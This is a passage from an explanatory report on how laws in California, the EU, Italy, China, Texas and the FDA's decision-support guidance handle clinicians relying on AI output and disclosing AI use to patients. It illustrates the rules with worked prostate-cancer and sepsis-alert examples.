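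The other routes vary in plausibility. As the calculation shows, a tool with fixed values will almost certainly rank treatments wrongly for some patients. People's tendency to follow advice is well established, so some of those patients will probably get a treatment that suits them less well. The idea that a shared model defeats the purpose of second opinions is more speculative. Richardson's participants worried that a patient who needs alternatives would never hear of them, but the evidence for this consists of patients' expectations and experiments on other questions.

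Researchers could test this without much difficulty. They could randomly assign urologists to see a single AI recommendation, a list of options from the AI or no AI output, then record their consultations with men with favorable intermediate-risk cancer. The guideline already names three treatments to discuss with these men, so the researchers would only have to count how many of the three came up and ask each man afterwards which ones he remembered being offered.

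## Laws against basing a clinical decision solely on AI

A law meant to stop clinicians from relying solely on AI can bar software from certain work, forbid decisions based solely on the software's output, or require hospitals to leave clinicians free to disagree with that output. The choice largely determines whether a hospital has to change anything. California's legislature tried all three approaches in a single bill between March and July 2026.

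### What California's law requires

California's governor signed the bill, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, notes that most California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year. The law requires hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent professional judgement whenever the output of a CDSS informs a patient's care. A CDSS here means AI whose predictions, recommendations or analyses aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. ArteraAI Prostate's risk score would count as CDSS output, and a chatbot's two paragraphs in favor of surveillance probably would too.

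The law also contains two bans. A hospital may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and it may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Reminders, record updates and other messages that need no professional judgement are exempt. (Another part of the act brings consumer health chatbots under California's medical privacy law.)

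The clinical rule doesn't mention sole reliance. Suppose the urologist had time to study her patient's chart and knew that she could disregard the Low result, but ordered surveillance without looking at anything else. Her hospital has probably complied with the rule, because the rule protects her ability to judge but doesn't require her to use it. Her ordinary duty to treat patients with reasonable care still applies.

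### How the test changed

Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter.

| Version (2026) | Main duty of a hospital | What it would have let through |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement | Records and messages that need no judgement |
| April 9 | Not use AI to replace that judgement | AI advice that a professional considers |
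| April 23 | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on a CDSS, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving it | Decisions with other grounds that a professional has weighed |
| June 22 | As in April, but the professional need only keep the ability to exercise judgement | Decisions with some other ground, however weak |
| July 2 and as signed | Take reasonable steps so that the professional keeps that ability | Sole reliance by a professional who was free to judge |

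The March version barred the use of AI in assessing patients, educating them and handing them over to colleagues, among other activities, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). Read literally, it would have stopped a radiologist from using software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, because reading scans takes judgement.

The California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, wanted a rule of this kind. It objected to arrangements in which AI makes the substantive decision and a clinician signs off on it, according to the committee analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The union called its standard "human in command", meaning that the licensed professional actually makes the decision. National Nurses United, its national organization, argued that AI blurs the line between assistance and substitution even when it only guides licensed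 work.

The experiments on wrong advice support the nurses' distrust of sign-offs. But a ban on AI wherever judgement is needed would also have removed helpful tools such as accurate prescribing alerts. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the March version because it would have covered tools that doctors use under their own direct supervision.

The Assembly's health committee responded by narrowing the ban to AI that "replaces" professional judgement. A coalition that included the health system Kaiser Permanente and Epic, a maker of electronic health records, found this wording too vague and feared it would still amount to a ban. The objection was reasonable, because a hospital buying a risk score can't know in advance whether its doctors will weigh the score or simply follow it, or, therefore, whether the purchase is legal. Device makers added that the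 bill might conflict with federal rules for AI in devices that the FDA already oversees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

That committee then introduced the "based solely" test. The test alone is easy to satisfy, because a doctor who follows the AI's recommendation after glancing at the patient's age can claim two grounds for her decision. The April text closed this gap by also requiring her to exercise independent judgement when approving the recommendation. Of all the versions, it came closest to forbidding sole reliance on AI even where a professional had signed off.

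The bill's definition of a "clinical decision" was also poorly drafted. It included assessing a patient, educating the family and handing a patient over, but didn't mention choosing a treatment. Staff of the Senate's health committee pointed this out and suggested dropping the definition. The list was not exhaustive, so a court would probably have counted treatment decisions anyway, but hospitals had a fair complaint about the omission.

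Scripps Health, a hospital system in San Diego, raised a deeper objection, arguing that a hospital cannot "ensure" that each of its clinicians does more than follow the AI's output. A hospital can train doctors, give them time and review their records, but it can't observe whether they thought before signing, and the April text would have held it responsible for that.

The June and July amendments dealt with this objection. In June, lawmakers stopped requiring the professional to exercise judgement and required only that they retain the ability to do so. In July, lawmakers changed the hospital's duty to taking reasonable steps and removed the words "based solely". They later also narrowed the definition of a CDSS, for example by excluding appointment software and patient education materials that don't require a license.

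### Who accepted the final version

The Assembly passed the April version of the bill 48 to 15 on May 21. Opposition remained strong in the Senate. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a letter to senators dated June 24, claimed that the bill would prohibit using AI in health care settings. That was a fair criticism of the March version, but by June the bill mainly targeted decisions based solely on AI. The letter also argued that medical standards of care and licensing boards already protect professional judgement.

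The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral after the July changes. Kaiser Permanente and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at the start of July but were no longer on the Senate's list of opponents in mid-August. Epic, Scripps, the radiologists' society and the device makers were still on it. The timing suggests that the new test satisfied many of the organizations that would have to comply with it, though lobbying positions can change for other reasons.

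The nurses' union continued to support the bill. In the August analysis, it still said the bill required a licensed professional to independently review and approve clinical decisions. The April text had required this, but the signed law does not. Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, described the result more accurately in a National Nurses United press release, saying that professionals "retain the ability" to exercise judgement.

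Bonta had justified the bill with the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on biased AI, but the clinicians in it were completely free to reject the AI's predictions. A hospital where the same thing happened would breach the law only if it had failed to take some reasonable step, and it is unclear whether that includes testing a model for bias before buying it. A regulator could argue that doctors can't exercise independent judgement about a tool their hospital never checked for defects.

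### What the law adds and who can enforce it

Part of the law restates older rules. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text, only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in the state, so AI already could not diagnose or treat patients. Doctors could already use AI as a tool if they met the standard of care. The law mainly adds a duty on hospitals, which decide how much time clinicians have and what their screens show.

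The ban on independent performance would probably also prevent a California clinic from copying the later stage of Utah's pilot, in which software renews prescriptions without a physician's review, because prescribing requires a license. Its effect on IDx-DR, the software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's reading, is less clear. If finding disease in a retinal photograph counts as diagnosis, a clinic that acts on the software's result alone may be using AI to perform a licensed function. The clinic might reply that the software only determines who should see a specialist.

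The legislature also weakened the bill's penalties. The April version made violations by a licensed facility or clinic subject to the enforcement rules for its license, under which a willful or repeated offense can be a misdemeanor. It also treated any violation as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. Neither clause is in the signed text. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July text, the remaining enforcement powers are the medical boards' authority over physicians and licensing boards' power to seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

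This leaves no specific penalty for breaching the hospital's central duty. The duty may be enforceable in other ways, because California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, and in August Senate staff still expected lawsuits under that law. A private plaintiff who won could get an injunction or restitution, but not damages for an injury. The licensing boards expected more complaints but couldn't estimate how many, because nobody had data on how often such violations occur.

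### The European right against automated decisions

European law has used the word "solely" for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has since 2018 given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision not to treat a cancer would surely qualify, but a reminder to book a routine blood test probably would not.

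The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exceptions for health data are narrower and generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even when an exception applies, the organization must protect the person's rights, which normally includes letting them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

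Article 22 usually doesn't apply to a decision that a clinician has signed. If the urologist can reject the Low result and has considered the man's PSA and scans, the decision is no longer based solely on the processing, even if she agrees with the result. A signature without a real review isn't enough, according to guidelines on automated decisions that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. But in practice, a patient who wants to rely on Article 22 has to show that the doctor's review wasn't real, and the medical record will contain little more than the doctor's signature.

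The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold banks scores for how likely people were to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank often couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

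A similar case could arise in medicine when a company's software calculates a probability of metastasis and a urologist draws strongly on it. If the ruling applies, her signature doesn't stop the decision from counting as solely automated, because the automated decision took place before the report reached her. The hospital might then need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice.

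But there are good reasons to doubt that courts would go this far. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Doctors can normally weigh a score against an examination, test results and a conversation with the patient, and they have a professional duty to use that information. The argument could also apply too broadly. Doctors draw strongly on a potassium level from an automatic blood analyzer, but few people would call that number a decision about the patient.

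A metastasis probability resembles a credit score more than a potassium level does, because it predicts a person's future from other people's records. The ruling therefore seems most likely to matter where a hospital ties a fixed response to a score, such as refusing a referral below a certain value, and staff almost never override it. A hospital can check this by counting how often staff override the response.

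### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few laws name so directly.

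Article 14 mainly requires the maker to build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the user to carry out. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article forbids a doctor from following the output without thinking. A maker could satisfy much of Article 14 with clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override button.

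Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. Planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained. The authority to disregard a tool is more useful if the hospital also gives people time to exercise that authority, so the word "support" in Article 26 may matter more than the reference to automation bias.

Hospitals don't yet have to comply with either article. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An EU amendment that took effect in July postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

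How the act applies to other clinical AI depends on device law. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. The EU's device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own phone may fall outside these rules, because its maker doesn't sell it for a medical purpose.

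A proposed revision of the EU's device rules could also narrow the reach of Article 14. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. If lawmakers adopted this, Article 14 would apply to medical devices only through later rules written for them. The safety assessment that devices already undergo, which supporters of the change can cite, focuses much more on the product than on how a busy ward uses it.

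### Italy and China

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of treatment, but always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. This rule is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even when automation isn't the sole basis for a decision, and regardless of the size of the effect. It is also clearer than California's test about who must decide. But Article 7 doesn't define what deciding involves, so an Italian urologist who signs an order for surveillance because of a Low result has formally made the decision. The article also sets no fine of its own.

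In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for online diagnosis and treatment. The rules require the doctor to see the patient personally on the platform, and they forbid AI software from impersonating or replacing the doctor. The doctor must also write the prescription personally, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

An inspector can enforce a rule like this without knowing what the doctor was thinking. If the platform's software produced the prescription, it may still break the rule even if a doctor later approves it. The rule could therefore also forbid a useful draft that the doctor checks carefully. It covers only online care, so a hospital doctor who uses AI at the bedside is subject to other rules, including the general requirement that only qualified doctors practice medicine.

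### Forty sepsis alerts in one shift

An example shows how these texts differ in practice. On a hospital ward, software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse receives 40 alerts during a twelve-hour shift. Each has an Accept button that starts standing orders for blood tests, fluids and a first dose of antibiotics. She accepts all 40, each within about five seconds.

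The nurse is invented, but hospitals do use such software. CalMatters' collection describes a sepsis tool that performed well in internal tests. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2017. A 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. Accepting every alert from such a tool would give many patients antibiotics they didn't need.

| Text | Do the 40 clicks breach it? | What the answer depends on |
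|---|---|---|
| AB 1979, March version | Yes, from the first alert | The software assesses patients, which takes judgement |
| AB 1979, April 23 version | Yes, for each alert she accepted without thinking | What she knew and considered before each click |
| AB 1979 as signed | Not by themselves | Whether she had the time, information and authority to decline |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly | Whether her review was empty and the effect on the patient significant |
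| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, as they don't yet apply | From August 2028, the tool's design and her training and support |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | Probably | Whether a doctor made the decision to treat |
| China's online care rules | No | They don't cover a hospital ward |

The hospital could have owed up to $100,000 in civil penalties for this one shift under the April version, if a court had counted each click as a violation, but it may owe nothing under the signed law. The ban on directing unlicensed staff doesn't apply because the nurse is licensed, though it would if a nursing assistant had accepted the alerts. A licensing board could still argue that clicks this fast add nothing to the assessment, so the software was performing it independently, but no court has interpreted "independently" yet.

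A nurse isn't a member of the medical profession under Article 7 of the Italian law, so there would be a breach even if she thought carefully about the decision. The hospital would have to show that a doctor made the decision, perhaps by approving the standing orders in advance. That defense is weak if only the software assessed whether this patient needed them. If Accept only called a doctor to the bedside, there would be no breach in Italy, and Article 22 would probably not apply either.

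### What could prove a breach

The obvious place to start is the hospital's own logs, which can show when each alert appeared, when the nurse clicked, and whether she opened the patient's chart in between. But they can't show everything she knew before the alert. She may have taken the patient's temperature two minutes earlier and already suspected sepsis, in which case five seconds was enough.

A run of acceptances is stronger evidence if a careful nurse would often have declined. Suppose that a careful nurse would decline 30% of these alerts, each independently of the others. The chance that she would accept all 40 is

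0.7⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

or less than one in a million. If she would decline only 5%, the chance is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the run proves little. An investigator therefore needs to know how often the alerts were wrong and how often a nurse could have noticed, which means reviewing a sample of the charts.

This would help to establish sole reliance, but the signed California law concerns the hospital's conduct, and simple arithmetic may be more useful for showing that. If a proper assessment takes ten minutes, 40 of them take six hours and 40 minutes, more than half of the shift. A hospital that also gave her a full load of patients left her very little ability to exercise judgement, regardless of its policy. Staffing records and alert counts could prove this without evidence of what she was thinking.

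A policy that sets a target for accepting alerts within a minute, a screen with no way to decline them, or a message reprimanding someone for declining one would also suggest that the hospital had not taken reasonable steps. (A companion bill, AB 2575, deals with retaliation against staff who depart from a tool's output.) A hospital could defend itself with records that show the opposite, such as a review of declined alerts that led to fewer false alarms.

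None of this evidence covers the patients whose sepsis the software missed, because there was no alert for anyone to accept. If the nurse had stopped looking for sepsis because the software usually warned her, she relied on it as much for these patients as for the other 40, and they may have suffered more. California's duty could apply, since the absence of an alert from a system that monitors every patient may also count as an output that informs their care. To find these cases, an investigator would have to start with the patients who developed sepsis and check what the software had estimated for them.

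## US device rules on a single recommendation versus a list of options

Regulators can set conditions on software before a hospital buys it. In the United States, this depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the maker has to follow the FDA's device rules, which can include getting clearance or approval before sale. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the device category in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA and its critics have since disagreed about whether software that names only one treatment should qualify for this exclusion.

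### The four criteria

Software escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of the act's criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets. In plain terms:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
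3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

ArteraAI Prostate analyzes images of biopsy tissue, so it fails the first criterion and is a device regardless of how it presents its results. A program that used only the pathologist's written grade, the PSA result and the clinical stage could meet the first two criteria, because the FDA generally treats written findings and single test results as medical information.

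The FDA takes the third criterion to cover software that informs or influences a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that advises patients directly can't meet it. The dispute began because the act doesn't specify how many recommendations the software has to provide.

The fourth criterion sets a stricter standard than the laws against sole reliance. A urologist who glanced at the PSA and then let the software decide would be relying on it primarily, though not solely. However, the criterion concerns the maker's intent, so the software's legal status would not change even if she relied on it completely.

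The FDA recommends that makers meet this criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software, including which patient groups it may work poorly for. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. An LLM can qualify on the same terms, according to a town hall transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

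All this lets a doctor check a recommendation, but she may not do so, or may not understand what she reads. Jabbour's heatmaps were meant to expose biased models, but clinicians still followed those models. The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but its staff said at the town hall that they had no specific advice on what kind of testing would be enough.

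### Why the FDA wanted a list in 2022

The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the act. It isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks a dispute with the agency. After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the FDA issued a final version in September 2022. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed that version in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), though the year in the title is wrong. Under the final version, software that gave a list of treatment options met the third criterion, whether or not the list was in order of priority, but software that gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" did not.

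The FDA cited automation bias as its reason, arguing that a user who sees a single answer is more likely than one who sees several options to accept it without considering other information. It therefore regarded single-answer software as directing the doctor. It also placed risk scores, treatment plans for individual patients and software for urgent decisions outside the third criterion.

Critics objected that Congress had not written such a rule. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a related complaint that the extra conditions held back new products. Barbara Evans, who petitioned the FDA over the guidance, argued that it restricted the information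 doctors receive and can therefore pass on to patients, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*. Her argument somewhat overstates the effect, because a company could still sell single-answer software if it followed the device rules, though some companies presumably decided the cost wasn't worth it.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. On January 29 the FDA issued a corrected text, the version discussed here. The correction removed leftover references to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third criterion but didn't change the policy on single recommendations.

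Under the new guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as "non-device", but FDA staff said at the town hall that it fails the third criterion, so it is still legally a device. This matters to companies planning products because the FDA can reverse a decision not to enforce its rules more easily than Congress can amend an act. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also warns that the agency keeps its right to regulate these tools.

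The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion (full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). There it explains that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. The sepsis software that sent a nurse 40 alerts in one shift would therefore be a device under both versions. But the FDA dropped its statement that a single answer makes the bias more likely. This was the main reason it had given for the rule that single-answer software fails the third criterion, yet it kept the rule. Gonzalez and Newberger understandably find the changes to this criterion "a bit confusing".

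### Artificial choices and hidden ones

The main practical objection to the 2022 rule, as summarized by the law firm Frier Levitt, is that it forced developers to add artificial choices to their tools even when guidelines pointed to a single best path. Suppose a patient has a serious infection, and laboratory tests and his allergies leave only one suitable antibiotic. A developer who wanted to avoid the device rules would have had to list that drug alongside worse ones. The extra options wouldn't help the doctor, and she might pick one of them in a hurry.

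For the man with prostate cancer, a single answer causes the opposite problem, because the choice among his three treatments depends on what he cares about. Software that returned only "active surveillance" would make that choice for him, and the screen would not show him or his urologist that he had other options.

These objections concern different patients, so both can be right. Enforcing the rules only where several options are appropriate is a sensible way to separate the two groups, provided someone can tell which group a patient belongs to.

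The FDA's evidence on automation bias has also drawn criticism. Cooley points out that the agency still supports its concern with a single article from 2004, before smartphones were common. The article, by M.L. Cummings, is a six-page conference paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That is thin support for a policy covering much of medical software, and the FDA could easily have cited newer work on doctors. Experiments with planted errors have repeatedly shown clinicians following wrong advice, so the evidence for the bias is much stronger than the FDA's one citation.

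Those experiments don't settle whether a list would help, though. Gaube's and Dratsch's participants, for example, saw one suggestion per image, and neither study had a group that saw several. A list might plausibly make people think of alternatives, but they may also take the first item and ignore the rest. So the FDA's critics have a stronger case against the agency's specific 2022 claim than against its general worry about over-reliance.

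### Three outputs for one patient

Suppose a program reads the man's written records, applies the urology guideline and shows its sources. It analyzes no images, so its treatment under each version of the guidance depends on the form of its output.

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, radiotherapy and surgery, in no order | Not a device | Not a device |
| The same three, ranked | Not a device, if the urologist can review the basis for the ranking | The same |
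| "Active surveillance" alone | A device | Still a device, and the FDA would probably enforce its rules, because the guideline supports three options |

The answer for a single recommendation could change if the man's cancer were low-risk, because surveillance is then the guideline's preferred option. The maker might argue that surveillance is also the only appropriate option. But the preferred option isn't necessarily the only appropriate one, and some men with low-risk cancer might still have good reasons to choose surgery.

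A ranked list needs more explanation than a plain one. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs by outcomes in clinical studies. It falls outside the device definition because it identifies the studies, shows the basis for the ranking and points out which studies best match the patient. In another example, software ranks depression treatments in a similar way but is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the best-matching studies.

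If the prostate program ranked treatments by survival alone, these conditions would require its maker to disclose that. But the program could be exempt from the device rules without value flexibility, so it could still put surgery first for every such man.

The guidance also doesn't require a list to be complete. A program that listed only surveillance and surgery would still provide a "list of treatment options", so it could apparently meet the third criterion even though the man might never hear about radiotherapy. A company whose program recommends only surveillance could add the other two treatments in small type underneath, which might change the program's legal status even though a busy urologist would still read only the top line.

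In 2022 the FDA counted risk scores for a specific disease as specific outputs, so software that gave them failed the third criterion. At the town hall, FDA staff said they would not enforce the rules against software that gives a single risk score if giving one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. "Clinically appropriate" seems to mean here that one number is a suitable way to present a risk. It can't mean that only one treatment is suitable, because a man with a 3% risk of metastasis may still have three suitable treatments.

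### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The examples in the guidance help somewhat, but they support different interpretations.

In one example, software that suggests diagnoses may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which is a demanding test. In another, software recommends one course of care for each patient with chronic low back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Many such patients could reasonably choose either, depending on how much pain they are willing to live with and how they feel about surgery. In their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) mark the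 back pain software as having one clinically appropriate output but don't explain how anyone established that.

If an option counts as the only appropriate one when no other is medically defensible, the prostate program can't recommend surveillance alone for this man without following the device rules. If a model or guideline only has to rate the option highest, almost any program could recommend a single option without following those rules, because every ranking without a tie has a top option. The diagnosis example supports the first, stricter reading, but the back pain example makes it hard to be sure that the FDA will apply it.

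A third example is software that takes patients' preferences into account in a treatment plan for cognitive impairment. A prostate program could similarly have the man answer questions about his priorities, then recommend the treatment that fits his answers. The maker could argue that only one option is appropriate given those answers. That would be more convincing than a recommendation based on survival alone, but it would depend on whether the questions covered everything that mattered to him and whether he understood them.

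For now, the software's maker is the first to decide whether one option is enough. The FDA offers an online questionnaire that companies can use to check their software against the criteria. A company that is unsure can ask the agency for a formal determination or for feedback, but the FDA presents both as optional. A company that asks for neither makes its own judgement for a whole category of patients, before a doctor has seen any of them. It has a financial reason to conclude that one option is enough, because it then avoids the cost of complying with the device rules.

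The FDA can disagree later, but only if it learns of the problem. A urologist who knows the guideline would see that the program had left out two treatments and could report it, but a general practitioner who relied on the program because he didn't know the guideline probably wouldn't notice.

When the FDA doesn't enforce its rules, hospitals also don't get a published summary of the agency's review like the one for ArteraAI Prostate. The fourth criterion still applies, so a company that relies on the enforcement policy should describe its validation results to users. But it can start selling the software before the FDA has checked that description or the company's claim that patients have only one appropriate option.

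## Telling patients that AI is an auxiliary tool

The FDA's criteria for decision-support software concern what a doctor can see and check, and don't require anyone to tell the patient about the software. The man with prostate cancer could therefore agree to surveillance without learning that a score from his biopsy slide had influenced his urologist's advice. Some laws now require doctors or hospitals to tell patients about AI. A hospital gives an auxiliary-tool notice when it adds that the AI is only an aid and that a professional decides. Giving notice is less than asking for consent, because a hospital can tell the man about the AI without giving him a choice about its use.

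### What a notice should contain

*Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, includes a sample notice for radiology patients. In it, the practice tells patients that the radiologist may use AI software "as a supportive tool", that the software doesn't replace the radiologist, and that the radiologist is responsible for reading the images. The practice also assures them that the software complies with federal health privacy rules and gives a contact for questions.

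The sample is easy to read, but a patient learns little from it. The word "may" leaves open whether software had any part in reading his scan, and it is unclear which step the software would perform. A man who hears only that AI was involved in his biopsy might think that it diagnosed his cancer and doubt the diagnosis, when a pathologist made the diagnosis and the software only estimated his risk.

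The sentence about the radiologist's role is a promise that the practice prints before she has seen the scan. Every patient gets the same sentence, whether the radiologist studies the images for ten minutes or accepts the software's findings at a glance. A patient can more easily hold a doctor to a specific promise, such as to explain what she considered besides the software's result.

The sample omits what the software can't judge and what alternatives the patient has, and it gives him no way to refuse. A separate TMLT sample, for software that transcribes the conversation with the doctor, lets patients opt in. If a practice used both samples, a patient could refuse the use of AI for the doctor's notes but not for reading his scan, which is more likely to affect his treatment. Recording a conversation raises its own privacy concerns, which may explain the difference.

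In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) proposes explanations that would better help patients make a decision. An explanation could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the patient's other options. Ankolekar warns against adding technical detail, because too much can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information.

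### A specimen for the prostate cancer patient

A hospital could give the man a notice like this one before the laboratory uploads his slide:

> A pathologist has already diagnosed your cancer. We would like to use AI software to estimate, from an image of your biopsy, the risk that the cancer will spread or cause your death within ten years. The software uses only the image, not your PSA, your scans, your other illnesses or which side effects would trouble you most. It does not choose a treatment. The usual options for a cancer like yours are regular monitoring, radiotherapy and surgery, and your urologist will discuss all three with you whatever the software's result. She will tell you what she recommends and what she considered besides the result, and you will decide together. You can refuse the software or ask a question by calling this number before Friday. If you refuse, we will plan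 your care from your other results.

The sentence about the three options would be just as true if the hospital had no AI. But it probably does the most to protect the patient, because once he has read it, he will notice if his urologist mentions only surveillance. It also commits her to a conversation that she can't replace with the Low result.

Patients have to receive the notice before the analysis for a refusal to be meaningful. The urologist can't forget the word "Low" once she has read it, even if the man asks her to disregard it. Refusing is fairly simple here because the score comes from a separate test. It would be much harder with software that monitors the records of every patient on a ward for signs of sepsis. If a hospital can't switch such software off for one patient, it shouldn't offer that patient the option to refuse.

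When the result arrives, the urologist should tell him the ten-year risk that "Low" stands for. If he is African American, she should give him the higher, less certain figure for men like him. Ankolekar suggests judging explanations by whether patients can answer basic questions afterwards. This man should be able to name his three options and at least one thing that the software didn't consider.

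### What the laws require

Texas has two disclosure laws. *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell their patients that they use it. *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when AI is used in relation to any health care service or treatment.

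California's AB 3030 is narrower and covers messages about a patient's health that a hospital, clinic or doctor's office produces with generative AI, according to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024). French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code* translates a rule for medical devices that learned from large amounts of data. Italy's Law 132/2025, printed in full in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives patients a right to information about the use of AI.

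| Law | Trigger | Timing | What the patient must learn | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | No deadline | That the practitioner uses AI | None |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in relation to care | By the date care begins | That the patient "is interacting with" AI | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
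| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message about the patient's health | In the message | That generative AI produced it, and how to reach a person | A licensed provider has read and reviewed it |
| France, L4001-3 | A professional uses a device that learned from large amounts of data | No deadline | That the professional uses it and, where appropriate, the resulting interpretation | None in the duty itself |
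| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Use of AI in health care | No deadline | That AI is in use | None in the right itself |

None of these laws requires a notice like the specimen. A doctor can comply with most of them by telling the man that AI played a part. They don't require her to mention the tool's limits or his other treatments, or to let him refuse the AI. The gap matters less because ordinary rules on informed consent already require doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives. But those rules don't work reliably, so patients still have reason to worry about missing an option.

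HB 149 is awkward to apply to the man's biopsy. Its wording comes from a rule for government chatbots, so a provider must disclose that the patient is interacting with an AI system, but the man never interacts with the software that examines his slide. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a Texas Medical Association article, reads the law as applying when the patient interacts with AI. TMLT reads it more broadly, as requiring providers to inform patients whenever they use AI in treatment. The law's wording on when disclosure is required supports TMLT's reading, but its wording on what providers must disclose fits Pierce's better. A cautious urologist would disclose the software anyway, since SB 1188 probably requires it.

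HB 149 calls for a clear, conspicuous disclosure in plain language, but it lets the provider put the disclosure on a separate web page and give the patient a link. A hospital could therefore comply without anyone mentioning AI to the patient in person. Pierce notes that SB 1188 doesn't specify how doctors should make the disclosure.

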